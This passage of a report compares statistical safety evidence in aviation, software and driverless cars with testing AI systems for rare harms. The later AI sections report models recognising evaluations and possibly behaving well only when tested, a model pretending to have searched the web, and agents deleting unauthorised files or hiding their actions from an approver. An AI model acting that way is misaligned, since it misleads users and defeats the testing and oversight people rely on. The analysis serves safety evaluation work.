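The second airspace easily meets the limit on standard deviation, although its collision risk is 41 percent above the target. That limit was useful mainly because it could be checked with a few flights. Between May 1976 and December 1977, the countries where aircraft were registered carried out preliminary certifications of aircraft and navigation systems under the specification. Only the other two limits, which applied to traffic as a whole, could show whether the target was achievable.

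The planners also intended the 50-to-70-mile limit to reveal a cluster of aircraft following the neighbouring track by mistake, but it is too loose for that. If every aircraft in the band were on the neighbouring track, an airspace that just met the limit would have a C(60) about 1.7 times as large as the target allows with an ordinary error of 3 miles, and about five times as large with an ordinary error of 1 mile. The FAA recognised in 1981 that the limit would no longer correspond to the risk if there were such a cluster, and that a new specification would also have to stop ordinary error from becoming too small.

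### Deciding how many flights to watch

To apply the limit on errors of 50 to 70 miles, analysts counted the aircraft that were that far off track when radar first detected them at the end of the crossing. The count depends partly on chance, so they needed a rule for how many flights to observe and how many large errors to accept. The planners treated the test as a choice between a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, which just meets the limit, and a rate of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, at which the modelled risk would be about twice the target.

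The planners could wrongly conclude that traffic meets the limit and reduce the spacing before it is safe, or wrongly conclude that traffic breaches the limit and leave airlines burning extra fuel needlessly. They wanted the chance of each error to be 5 percent.

With a fixed sample, this required 120,900 flights. On average, radar would find

120,900 × 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 16

large errors at the lower rate and 31 at the higher one. Traffic passes the test if there are 22 or fewer, and fails if there are 23 or more. At the lower rate, bad luck produces 23 or more about 5 percent of the time. At the higher rate, good luck produces 22 or fewer about equally often.

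Giving the two mistakes the same probability is a policy choice, and a cautious regulator might want a smaller chance of the unsafe one. Reducing that chance to 1 percent while leaving the other at 5 percent would take about 185,000 flights. The 5 percent chance of the unsafe mistake also applies only when the true rate is at least double the limit. Traffic with one and a half times the permitted rate would pass about 42 percent of the time. The test can therefore rule out a large breach fairly reliably, but not a moderate one.

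The planners preferred a sequential test, in which analysts review the evidence after every flight and stop as soon as it is strong enough. Each large error is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it doubles the odds in favour of that rate. Each flight without one reduces the odds very slightly. After n flights with k large errors, the likelihood ratio is

2^k × e^(−0.00013n).

In the standard form of such a test, with both error rates at 5 percent, traffic fails when this ratio reaches 19 and passes when it falls to 1/19. Analysts keep monitoring the traffic while the ratio is between those values.

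| Large errors so far | Traffic passes after | Traffic fails if they occur within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22,600 flights | – |
| 5 | 49,300 flights | 4,000 flights |
| 10 | 76,000 flights | 30,700 flights |
| 15 | 102,600 flights | 57,300 flights |

If traffic just meets the limit, the sequential test takes about 66,000 flights on average, a little over half the fixed sample. It ends sooner if traffic is much better or much worse than the limit. If there were 300 flights a day and radar observed them all, the fixed sample would take about 13 months and the sequential test about seven.

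These error rates hold only if analysts follow the plan. The FAA warned that drawing a conclusion while the plan still called for more observations would raise the chance of a wrong decision. This mattered because the monitoring that began in early 1978 did not at first give the planners enough confidence to approve the new spacing.

The test is also simple because it treats all errors in the band alike. If analysts instead sorted the errors into five equally common types and tested each type separately to the same standard, each type would be a fifth as frequent, so they would need about 600,000 flights. The FAA thought that sorting errors was worthwhile for finding and fixing their causes, but that controlling each type separately could require enough monitoring to cancel out the benefit.

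### The four height limits

For RVSM, ICAO set four limits on total height error, the difference between an aircraft's actual height and its assigned level. Traffic as a whole has to meet all four at once.

| Size of height error | Share of flight time must be less than | Equivalent to one second in |
|---|---|---|
| 300 feet or more | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 8 minutes |
| 500 feet or more | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 79 hours |
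| 650 feet or more | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,700 hours |
| 950 to 1,050 feet | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 16,000 hours |

The number in the last row equals the maximum chance that a passing pair have lost their vertical separation. The model aircraft is about 50 feet tall, so two aircraft assigned to levels 1,000 feet apart overlap if one is between 950 and 1,050 feet out of place towards the other. Either aircraft can make the error, which doubles the chance, but only half of such errors are towards the other aircraft, which cancels the doubling. Two aircraft can also overlap if each is about 500 feet out of place towards the other, so the limits on smaller errors matter too.

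Analysts can't realistically check the last limit by counting, so they fit a curve to the errors they have measured and use its tail to estimate how often rare errors occur. This is weaker evidence than the lateral count, because two curves that fit the ordinary errors equally well can lead to very different estimates of how often errors reach 1,000 feet.

### Approving aircraft and measuring their height

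An aircraft needs approval from the country that registers it or the country responsible for its operator before it can use the reduced spacing. Authorities can approve a group of aircraft that share a design, pressure-sensing system and equivalent altitude equipment. They also review the operator's maintenance, because altimetry errors can grow as equipment ages. The aircraft must have two working altitude measurement systems, a device that automatically holds its level, and an alert that warns the crew if it strays from that level. Pilots compare the altimeters every hour and notify controllers if they differ by more than 200 feet.

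All these checks can miss an error in the aircraft's altimetry system. The crew flies by the altimeter, and the transponder sends controllers a height from the same system. An aircraft could be 300 feet too low while its instruments and the controller's screen both showed it at the right level.

Monitoring agencies therefore measure height independently. Ground stations track aircraft as they pass overhead, and technicians can carry portable GPS units on board. The true height of a flight level varies with air pressure, so analysts compare the measured height with the true height of the assigned level at that time and place. ICAO requires the measurement error to average zero, with a standard deviation of no more than 50 feet.

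An aircraft's altimetry error usually stays about the same from flight to flight until the system is damaged or repaired. One good measurement therefore stays useful for a long time, and agencies try to measure every aircraft, or at least every combination of aircraft type and operator. The North Atlantic programme measured around 80 percent of the expected aircraft while checking that the new spacing would be safe. The autopilot or crew can also cause large departures from the assigned level, but these typically last only 30 to 180 seconds, so agencies look for them wherever radar covers the traffic.

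An agency judging a single aircraft can make the same two mistakes as one judging an airspace. ICAO considers an aircraft non-compliant if its total height error is 300 feet or more, but gives 350 feet as an example of the measured error at which an agency should act, so that fewer sound aircraft are wrongly flagged. If the measurements follow a bell curve with the largest permitted scatter, an aircraft with a true error of exactly 300 feet will reach the 350-foot trigger only about 16 percent of the time. To avoid missing non-compliant aircraft that measure below 350 feet, the agency also investigates any aircraft with a measured error of 170 feet or more, which it classes as "aberrant".

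When an aircraft exceeds the higher trigger, the agency informs the operator and the responsible authority, which can suspend the approval if nobody finds a satisfactory explanation. After a repair, an independent system has to measure the aircraft again. ICAO also allows analysts to leave an error out of later risk estimates if they judge that its cause is gone. This is reasonable when a mechanic has replaced a faulty part, but riskier when retraining is supposed to prevent a mistake, because the estimate improves before anyone has evidence that the training worked.

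### Africa and the Indian Ocean

Fifty-three states planned to introduce RVSM in the Africa Indian Ocean region in September 2006. A year earlier, Moek and Smeltink (2005) calculated in *Pre Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM in the Africa Indian Ocean* whether the region would meet the targets for technical risk and for risk from all causes. The region had no ground stations to measure height, so the researchers, from the Dutch centre NLR, used European measurements for each aircraft type, weighted by that type's share of African flying. For a few rarely used types without measurements, they assumed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 81.7 feet.

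The estimates met two of the four height limits and missed the other two:

| Size of height error | Limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 feet or more | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 500 feet or more | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 650 feet or more | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 950 to 1,050 feet | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

Moek and Smeltink did not treat this as a failure, because ICAO had derived the limits for one family of error curves. A curve of another shape can include more 500-foot errors than the limits allow even when the chance of vertical overlap is low enough. The same problem had occurred in Europe. Moek and Smeltink calculated the chance of overlap directly and got 1.61 × 10⁻⁸, slightly below the maximum of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸.

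The researchers also needed to know how often aircraft passed each other. ICAO's method uses the three adjacent control centres with the busiest traffic, so that averaging across the region doesn't hide a dangerous area. They chose Kano in Nigeria, N'Djamena in Chad and Brazzaville in Congo, but Libya, Egypt and the Democratic Republic of Congo had sent no usable traffic data by then. The available records were also inconsistent. For Algiers, monthly totals implied about 9,400 flight hours a month, whereas the records of individual flights implied 6,600.

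The three centres averaged 0.384 passings per flight hour. The estimated chance that a passing pair overlapped sideways was 0.106, assuming that aircraft with satellite navigation did half the flying. With two accidents per collision and a small correction of 1.027 for sideways and vertical drift, the technical risk was

2 × 1.61 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.106 × 0.384 × 1.027 ≈ 1.35 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour.

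This was below the target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ by a factor of about 1.9. The researchers guessed that gaps in the traffic data could make the passing rate wrong by up to a factor of two. They judged the margin sufficient, but twice as many passings would raise the risk to 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, slightly above the target. If every aircraft used satellite navigation, the better sideways accuracy would raise the risk to 3.0 × 10⁻⁹.

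The estimate for all causes was much worse. It drew on seven large height deviations that states had reported in 2004 and 2005, and on twelve near misses from 2003 in places where the researchers could estimate the number of flight hours. They divided these into three groups. The estimates below apply the same formula to each:

| Type of event | Number of events | Fatal accidents per flight hour |
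|---|---|---|
| Deviation that did not reach another level | 6 | 35 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Levelling off at the wrong level | 3 | 26 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Crossing a level without proper clearance | 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Together they come to about 65 × 10⁻⁹, or 13 times the target of 5 × 10⁻⁹. The six deviations in the first row lasted just over two hours in total, out of about 204,000 hours of flying. In one, an aircraft was 700 feet from its level for 50 minutes, and in another, an aircraft was 1,700 feet away for 20 minutes. With so few events, the result depends heavily on the curve chosen to represent them. The table uses the most cautious of four curves. The most favourable would reduce the first figure to 15 × 10⁻⁹, but the total would still be nine times the target.

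The researchers also had to guess how long aircraft had stayed at the wrong level, because the reports did not give the time. They assumed each aircraft had been there since its last waypoint, an average of 15 minutes. If the true average was five minutes, the second figure would fall by two-thirds. However, this part of the model assumes that mistakes happen regardless of where other aircraft are. A controller's mistake often involves a second aircraft already nearby, so the model can understate the risk.

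Moek and Smeltink concluded that the region needed significant measures to reduce incidents, and proper reporting of those that occurred. The reported total was probably too low, because some states had sent no reports and others may have reported only some of their incidents.

### Why counting errors worked

The North Atlantic test was practical because large errors, though rare, happened often enough to count. In the fixed sample of 120,900 flights, traffic at the limit would be expected to produce about 16 errors between 50 and 70 miles, but fewer than 0.01 collisions. The analysts could get an answer in about a year and, if it was unfavourable, look for the causes of the errors they had found.

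They also did not need anyone to admit a mistake. A crew that has entered the wrong waypoint may not know it is off track, but coastal radar can still record its position. Height monitors can likewise detect altimetry errors. The African estimate of risk from all causes depended largely on reports from controllers and pilots, and a form with no incidents could mean either safe flying or poor reporting. Mauritius and Johannesburg sent blank forms for some months, which the researchers counted as months without a deviation. A region that reports honestly will look more dangerous than an equally safe one that does not, so a target based on such reports can discourage people from making them.

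Finally, the people making the decision had agreed on how errors related to collisions. An aircraft 55 miles off track usually doesn't hit another aircraft, and without the model an airline could argue that 23 such flights in 120,900 were harmless. The planners had accepted the model and the limits before they collected the data, so they could focus on whether traffic met the limits. The African researchers had more room for judgement. When their estimates missed two of the height limits, they relied on the calculated chance of overlap instead. Their explanation was sound, but accepting it also meant trusting the tail of a curve based on aircraft measured in Europe.

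## What AI testing can show about rare harms

Before loosening a restriction, a developer can run an AI system many times and count its failures. If the trials are independent and each has the same chance p of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5 percent of the time.

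| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Failures a year at that rate, in 10¹² interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 billion |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1,000 |

The last column uses the number of interactions from the illustrative risk budget, which allowed each developer a risk of 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ per interaction for each route to catastrophe. To show by testing alone that a system met that limit, a developer would need 6 × 10¹⁷ trials without a failure, equivalent to 600,000 years of use.

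A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a tester who saw one failure in 3,000 trials could claim only that the failure rate was below 1 in 630. Confidence of 95 percent may also be too low when a wrong answer could be catastrophic. *An Aircraft Separation Algorithm with Feedback and Perturbation*, by White at NASA, argues that the quality of an experiment should match the risk it deals with. To show that aircraft lose separation on fewer than one flight in ten million, White would accept only a one-in-a-billion chance that the experiment was misleading, a figure that allows for 100 types of incident. That takes 210 million trials, seven times as many as the 3/n rule requires.

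### The limits that software engineers found

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control airliners. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait about 114 years.

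Testers also repair the faults they find, so a program becomes more reliable as testing continues. Butler and Finelli projected this improvement for six programs. In one, testers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Common faults tend to appear early, so each later repair usually removes a rarer fault and improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it did not.

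Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a clean record should change a reasonable person's mind. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without a failure should put the chance of another t hours without one at

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of observation without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%. Establishing the same chance for a billion hours would require first observing a billion hours without a failure.

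An observer who already has reason to trust the system can claim more. In the general formula, the chance is

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ,

where a and b describe what the observer believed before the test. If a is 1, the observer began by expecting even odds of lasting b hours, and the test raises that to b + t₀. Someone who wants even odds of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must have started at 999,000. The test has supplied a thousandth of the confidence, and the rest has to come from other evidence.

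Littlewood and Strigini found the usual sources of such evidence too weak. If a company's methods have produced ten sufficiently reliable products out of ten, an observer with no other information should still see a 1 in 12 chance that the next product won't be reliable enough. That is too much doubt to support a claim of one in a billion. A mathematical proof can be much stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may not match the real system or surroundings.

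Both kinds of evidence are harder to get for AI. A new model can often do things its predecessors could not, so their safety records are a poor guide to its safety. Proving that a model never gives a harmful answer would require a complete formal description of harmful answers, which nobody has.

Evidence about how developers built the system may be more useful than test results. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the argument for their safety. They criticise AI safety cases that rely mainly on the developer not having found problems before release. An AI developer could, for example, change a model's training to limit what it learns about biological weapons. This would be a good reason to expect fewer dangerous answers, but it is hard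 to convert into a numerical estimate of risk.

### Candidates for an AI precursor

The North Atlantic planners avoided this problem by counting large navigation errors, a precursor that was more frequent than collisions and could lead to them. An AI precursor would likewise have to be common enough to count, detectable without anyone reporting it, and linked to the harm by a model that people accept.

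One candidate is a filter miss, in which a dangerous answer gets past the program that should block it. Auditors can count misses by sending test requests or by having a second program check a sample of real conversations. But misses are only weakly linked to harm. For a miss to cause an attack, the person asking must intend one, the answer must give help they could not easily get elsewhere, and the attempt must succeed. The probability of each is not well known. In the laboratory trial, even unfiltered models gave novices no clear advantage on the core tasks. A developer can use the miss rate to compare two filters, but halving the rate may not halve the harm.

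Another candidate is an unauthorised action, such as a software agent deleting files it had no permission to touch or misleading its user about what it has done. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured 20 types of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, including some unauthorised actions. In one type, which they call calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. This happened in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, easily often enough to count.

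The link between an AI system's behavior and harm is direct when an agent deletes a company's records, because the deletion is itself the harm. The link is much weaker for catastrophes. The OpenAI study does not estimate how often any of the 20 types of behavior leads to harm, and a model that pretends to search the web is not necessarily more likely to evade its operators' control. Developers would need evidence that minor and severe failures have a common cause before using the minor ones to predict the severe ones.

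Near misses are more clearly linked to actual harm when the proposed change is to remove a human operator. Suppose an agent proposes a destructive change in one task out of 10,000, and an employee who must approve each change stops 99 percent of them. Damage occurs in about one task in a million. Over 300,000 tasks, the company would expect 0.3 destructive changes to get through and the employee to stop about 30. From those 30, it can estimate that without the employee, damage would occur in about one task in 10,000, or about 100 times as often.

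The estimate depends on the employee recognising destructive changes. The record of stopped changes omits any that the employee approved by mistake, but the company could plant harmful proposals to measure how often the employee misses one. The estimate also depends on the agent behaving the same way when nobody is checking. Near misses are therefore the best of the three candidates for ordinary accidents, but they would provide little evidence about an agent that hides what it is doing.

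### Forecasting rare answers

Testers can also learn more from each question by asking it repeatedly. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 9,999 times and answer it once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, 1.6 percent of the requests produced a harmful answer, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74 percent produced at least one.

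A question's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a particular behaviour. It is a little like an aircraft's distance from its track, because testers can use it to measure how close a question comes to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used it at Anthropic to forecast what would happen when people asked many more questions than the testers had.

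Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each question in a sample.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. If the extremes follow a common statistical pattern called a Gumbel distribution, the points fall roughly on a straight line.
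4. Extend the line to find the score that only one question in 10,000 or 100,000 would reach, and convert it back to a probability.

For example, suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of questions rises tenfold.

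| Number of questions | Chance for the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would probably see no failures and might conclude that the model was safe. The forecast would give an earlier warning.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 questions about each substance, so the researchers could make a forecast from a small sample and check it against the larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72 percent were.

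The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, and a low forecast is more dangerous than a high one. A simpler method fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, and its forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time. Fitting a bell curve to navigation errors also underestimates the risk.

Most of these experiments measured the chance that an AI system would produce one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating thousands of answers. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key piece of information. The method correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether more than half of the answers to the riskiest question would contain that information.

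The forecast can fail if future questions come from a different mix than the sample, or if attackers change their approach when they learn how the model responds. The ten highest scores also depend partly on luck, and a small sample may not reach the straight part of the curve. The researchers tested forecasts over at most three powers of ten, but going from 90,000 questions to the 10¹² interactions in the risk budget would require a forecast over about seven.

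### Reaching rarer failures with fewer trials

Estimating a tiny elicitation probability by repeated sampling is expensive, so Angell and colleagues made it cheaper by deliberately creating an unsafe version of the model. They changed its internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from that version, and then corrected for the change. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is on average a thousandth as likely to give each of them. The estimated chance for the original is

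50 × 0.001 ÷ 500 = 1 in 10,000.

Someone sampling the original model directly would need about 10,000 answers to find a single harmful one. In the experiments, this method matched the results of direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. However, it requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single exchanges with small models. It also depends on a second AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

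*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only a model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial systems. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, and generates variations on them. If each round keeps the top tenth, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000. This small probability is calculated by multiplying larger ones, as in Reich's collision model.

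The researchers used as few as 200 trials per estimate, and the models they tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For those two models, they studied excessively long responses, which cost money but are not otherwise dangerous. Because the prompts were artificial strings of words, the results can be used to compare models fairly but not to estimate how often real users would see the behaviour.

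### Test questions and real use

The 3/n rule applies only to the mix of questions the tester sampled. Asking the same 1,000 questions 3,000 times each gives three million trials but reveals little about the questions left out. Many safety tests also deliberately use unusually difficult or hostile requests, which are good for finding faults but don't show how often the system fails in ordinary use.

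OpenAI's Williams and colleagues tried to solve this by replaying real conversations. They took about 1.3 million conversations from four periods between August 2025 and March 2026, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. A new model then wrote the next response, and another AI model checked it for the 20 types of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic to test their forecasts.

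When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84 percent of cases. For the types that could also be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the replays were right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the difficult prompts.

The forecasts of actual rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were better for most of the rates that changed substantially. The largest error was 21-fold, for calculator hacking, which had a forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 responses and an actual rate of 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product. The researchers estimated that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

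An error of that size would be acceptable for many decisions, but replays have two limits that matter more here. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The replayed conversations also took place under the old restrictions. If a developer loosens a biology filter, people who had stopped asking certain questions may start again, and others may arrive because they have heard about the change. Old conversations contain few of the requests these people would make. Williams and colleagues warn against relying on the method when a new model can do something substantially new.

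### Models that recognise tests

A test can also mislead if the model treats it differently from real use. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can often recognise when they are being evaluated, and the OpenAI study found the same with a newer model, GPT-5.2. When the researchers asked it to classify records of its own earlier work, it classified 98.9 to 100 percent of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain most of the difference.

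A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently in one, so the researchers also examined the reasoning the model wrote while working. In tests of whether it would deceive or cheat, 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases included explicit reasoning that it might be in an evaluation, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. A grader judged that these thoughts affected the model's decisions more often in such tests than in replayed conversations.

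A model that recognises tests could make the statistical evidence much weaker. Suppose it recognises 99 percent of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only 30,000 of three million clean trials would then provide information about its behaviour in real use. The tester would believe the failure rate is below one in a million, but the evidence would only support a rate below one in 10,000. Even that claim would be too strong if the model misbehaves only when it is certain that nobody is testing it.

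More realistic tests help. GPT-5.2 recognised that it was being tested, or considered the possibility, at rates in replayed conversations that were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, which edit files and use other programs, because testers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the responses of those systems, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding work. With little supporting information, the imitation fooled an AI judge 11.6 percent of the time. With the original records, a copy of the code and similar aids, it fooled the judge 49.5 percent of the time, about as often as if the judge had been guessing.

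### Attackers, shared faults and updates

Random sampling is a poor model of an attacker because an attacker can repeat a request until it works. If a request has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting one. Rewording the request can be even more effective. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 percent.

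Engineers can test a bridge with a heavier load than it will carry and reasonably assume it will hold lighter ones. Littlewood and Strigini warned that software usually lacks this continuity, and the rewording results show the same problem in language models. A model that nearly always refuses one version of a request may often answer another with the same meaning. A low average failure rate therefore offers limited protection against a person searching for wordings the model will answer.

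Developers often add a second safeguard, such as a filter that checks the model's answers. If the model gives a dangerous answer to one hostile request in 1,000, and the filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, the combined failure rate is one in a million only if the two fail independently. If the same unusual wording defeats both, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000.

Butler and Finelli discussed this problem in aircraft computers that run several separately written programs and compare the results. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. There is a hint of this in AI too, since of 25 rewordings of the xenophobia request, the same one was the most effective against both Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. One example proves little, but a developer who wants to claim a combined failure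 rate of one in a million should test the two safeguards together, which again takes three million trials.

After a developer updates a model, its old test results are only prior evidence about the new version. Even small changes may matter. In the OpenAI study, misbehaviour rates typically varied more during a single model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions and shifts in what people asked may each have caused some of this variation.

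### The advantages of cheap trials and detailed logs

Repeating a test after an update is much easier for AI than for aircraft. Collecting the fixed sample of 120,900 flights over the North Atlantic would have taken about 13 months. A developer can run many AI trials at once, and if each costs one cent, including the check for failures, 120,900 trials cost about $1,200. At that price, testing for a one-in-a-million failure with three million trials would cost $30,000, which is affordable. Testing for a one-in-a-billion failure with three billion trials would cost $30 million, which the largest companies could afford.

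Butler and Finelli made an exception to their argument for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system receives one input a day in use, but testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing it to their standard would take 1.3 years instead of a million years. White could also test his simulated aircraft quickly, running 370 million trials in 25 hours on a desktop computer.

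Real use also leaves much better records than ocean flights did. A developer's logs can contain every word of a conversation and every command an agent gave. Investigators can replay a failure, change one detail at a time, and find out what caused it. A service with 10¹² interactions a year reaches three billion in about 26 hours. But people or software must check those interactions, and a log does not show what a user later did in a laboratory. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model without the developer having any record of it.

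Looking back after nearly two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that cheaper computing had made far more testing possible, and denied ever having set a fixed limit on what testing could show. They argued that with enough trials, the main doubt is whether the test setup and the method of recognising failures can be trusted. This applies strongly to AI, where another model often judges whether an output is a failure. If that model misses half of all failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no detected failures rises from 3/n to 6/n, and running more trials can bring it back down. But more trials won't help with a kind of failure the model can't recognise at all.

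Littlewood and Strigini also recommended choosing designs that make evidence easier to collect. A developer could apply this when deciding how far to loosen a restriction. Allowing an agent to make ten specified kinds of change without approval, rather than any change, leaves far fewer situations to test and makes it easier to define what counts as a failure. The developer could then add evidence from limited operation, as robotaxi companies have done.

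## Removing the human driver from cars

A driverless taxi is probably the AI system most like an aircraft on an ocean track. The main harm is a collision, miles are a natural unit for measuring risk, and human drivers provide a baseline. The restriction is a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and takes over when the software makes a mistake. Companies have now removed that person in several American cities, so we can compare what they knew beforehand with what happened.

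### The mileage a clean record would need

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel for their record alone to show that they were as safe as human drivers. US road deaths in 2013 came to 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's test fleet of 55 cars had covered 1.3 million miles.

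A fleet that does have fatal crashes needs to drive far more miles. If its death rate is close to that of human drivers, analysts would have to observe 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to measure the rate to within 20 percent, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. Injuries are more common, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough to support a claim that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

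Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, was disappointed that RAND's paper mentioned neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had described the same problem in aircraft software in 1993. Kalra and Paddock, who wrote the RAND paper, reached the same conclusion for cars, that test driving could not settle the question before release and developers would need other kinds of evidence.

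### What companies and regulators required instead

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven about 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel by then, roughly 1/4,000 of RAND's figure. They had driven millions more with a safety driver. When a safety driver takes over, engineers can work out whether the car would otherwise have crashed, so these miles give them near misses to study as well as crashes.

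Waymo bases each release on a safety case whose overall goal is an "absence of unreasonable risk". Its engineers divide up the possible hazards, set acceptance criteria for them, and check each new version of the software before it goes on the road. In one study, the company compared its software with a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. In another, it simulated the software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it took the place of the other driver.

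These criteria exist before the decision, as aviation's did. However, Waymo's public account gives no maximum accident rate for a release, so an outsider cannot repeat the decision or tell how close it was.

Regulators have not supplied a number either. California's 2018 deployment rules required a company to certify that it had tested its vehicles and was satisfied that they were safe for public roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles could suspend a permit if it found an unreasonable risk. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver, but the accident rate of careful drivers is unknown because nobody records how many miles they drive.

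The European Union came closer to setting a target level of safety. A 2022 regulation gives an indicative figure of no more than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At 25 miles an hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, and demonstrating it would take about 750 million miles without a death.

### Using safe miles to justify more

A company that cannot prove its cars safe enough for a lifetime of use can try to justify using them for the next few months. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini calculated how much further driving an accident-free record supports in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022). They ask for a stated probability, such as 90 percent, that the self-driving system will cause no accident in the next stage of driving.

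The method starts from what the developer believed before operation. Suppose simulation and track tests justify 80 percent confidence that the cars are safe enough that an accident in early operation is very unlikely. The remaining 20 percent is the chance that the cars have a serious fault of unknown severity. One car then runs for a month without an accident, and the developer wants to know whether three cars can run for the next month.

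The calculation uses the fault severity that would make the next stage riskiest. A very dangerous fault would probably have caused an accident already, and a very mild one would probably cause none in the next stage either. The worst case is in between, and here it is a fault with a 61 percent chance of causing no accident in the first month.

1. After the clean month, the chance that the design is faulty falls from 20 percent to (0.20 × 0.61) ÷ (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.61), or about 13 percent.
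2. A faulty design has a 0.61³, or 23 percent, chance of completing three more car-months without an accident.
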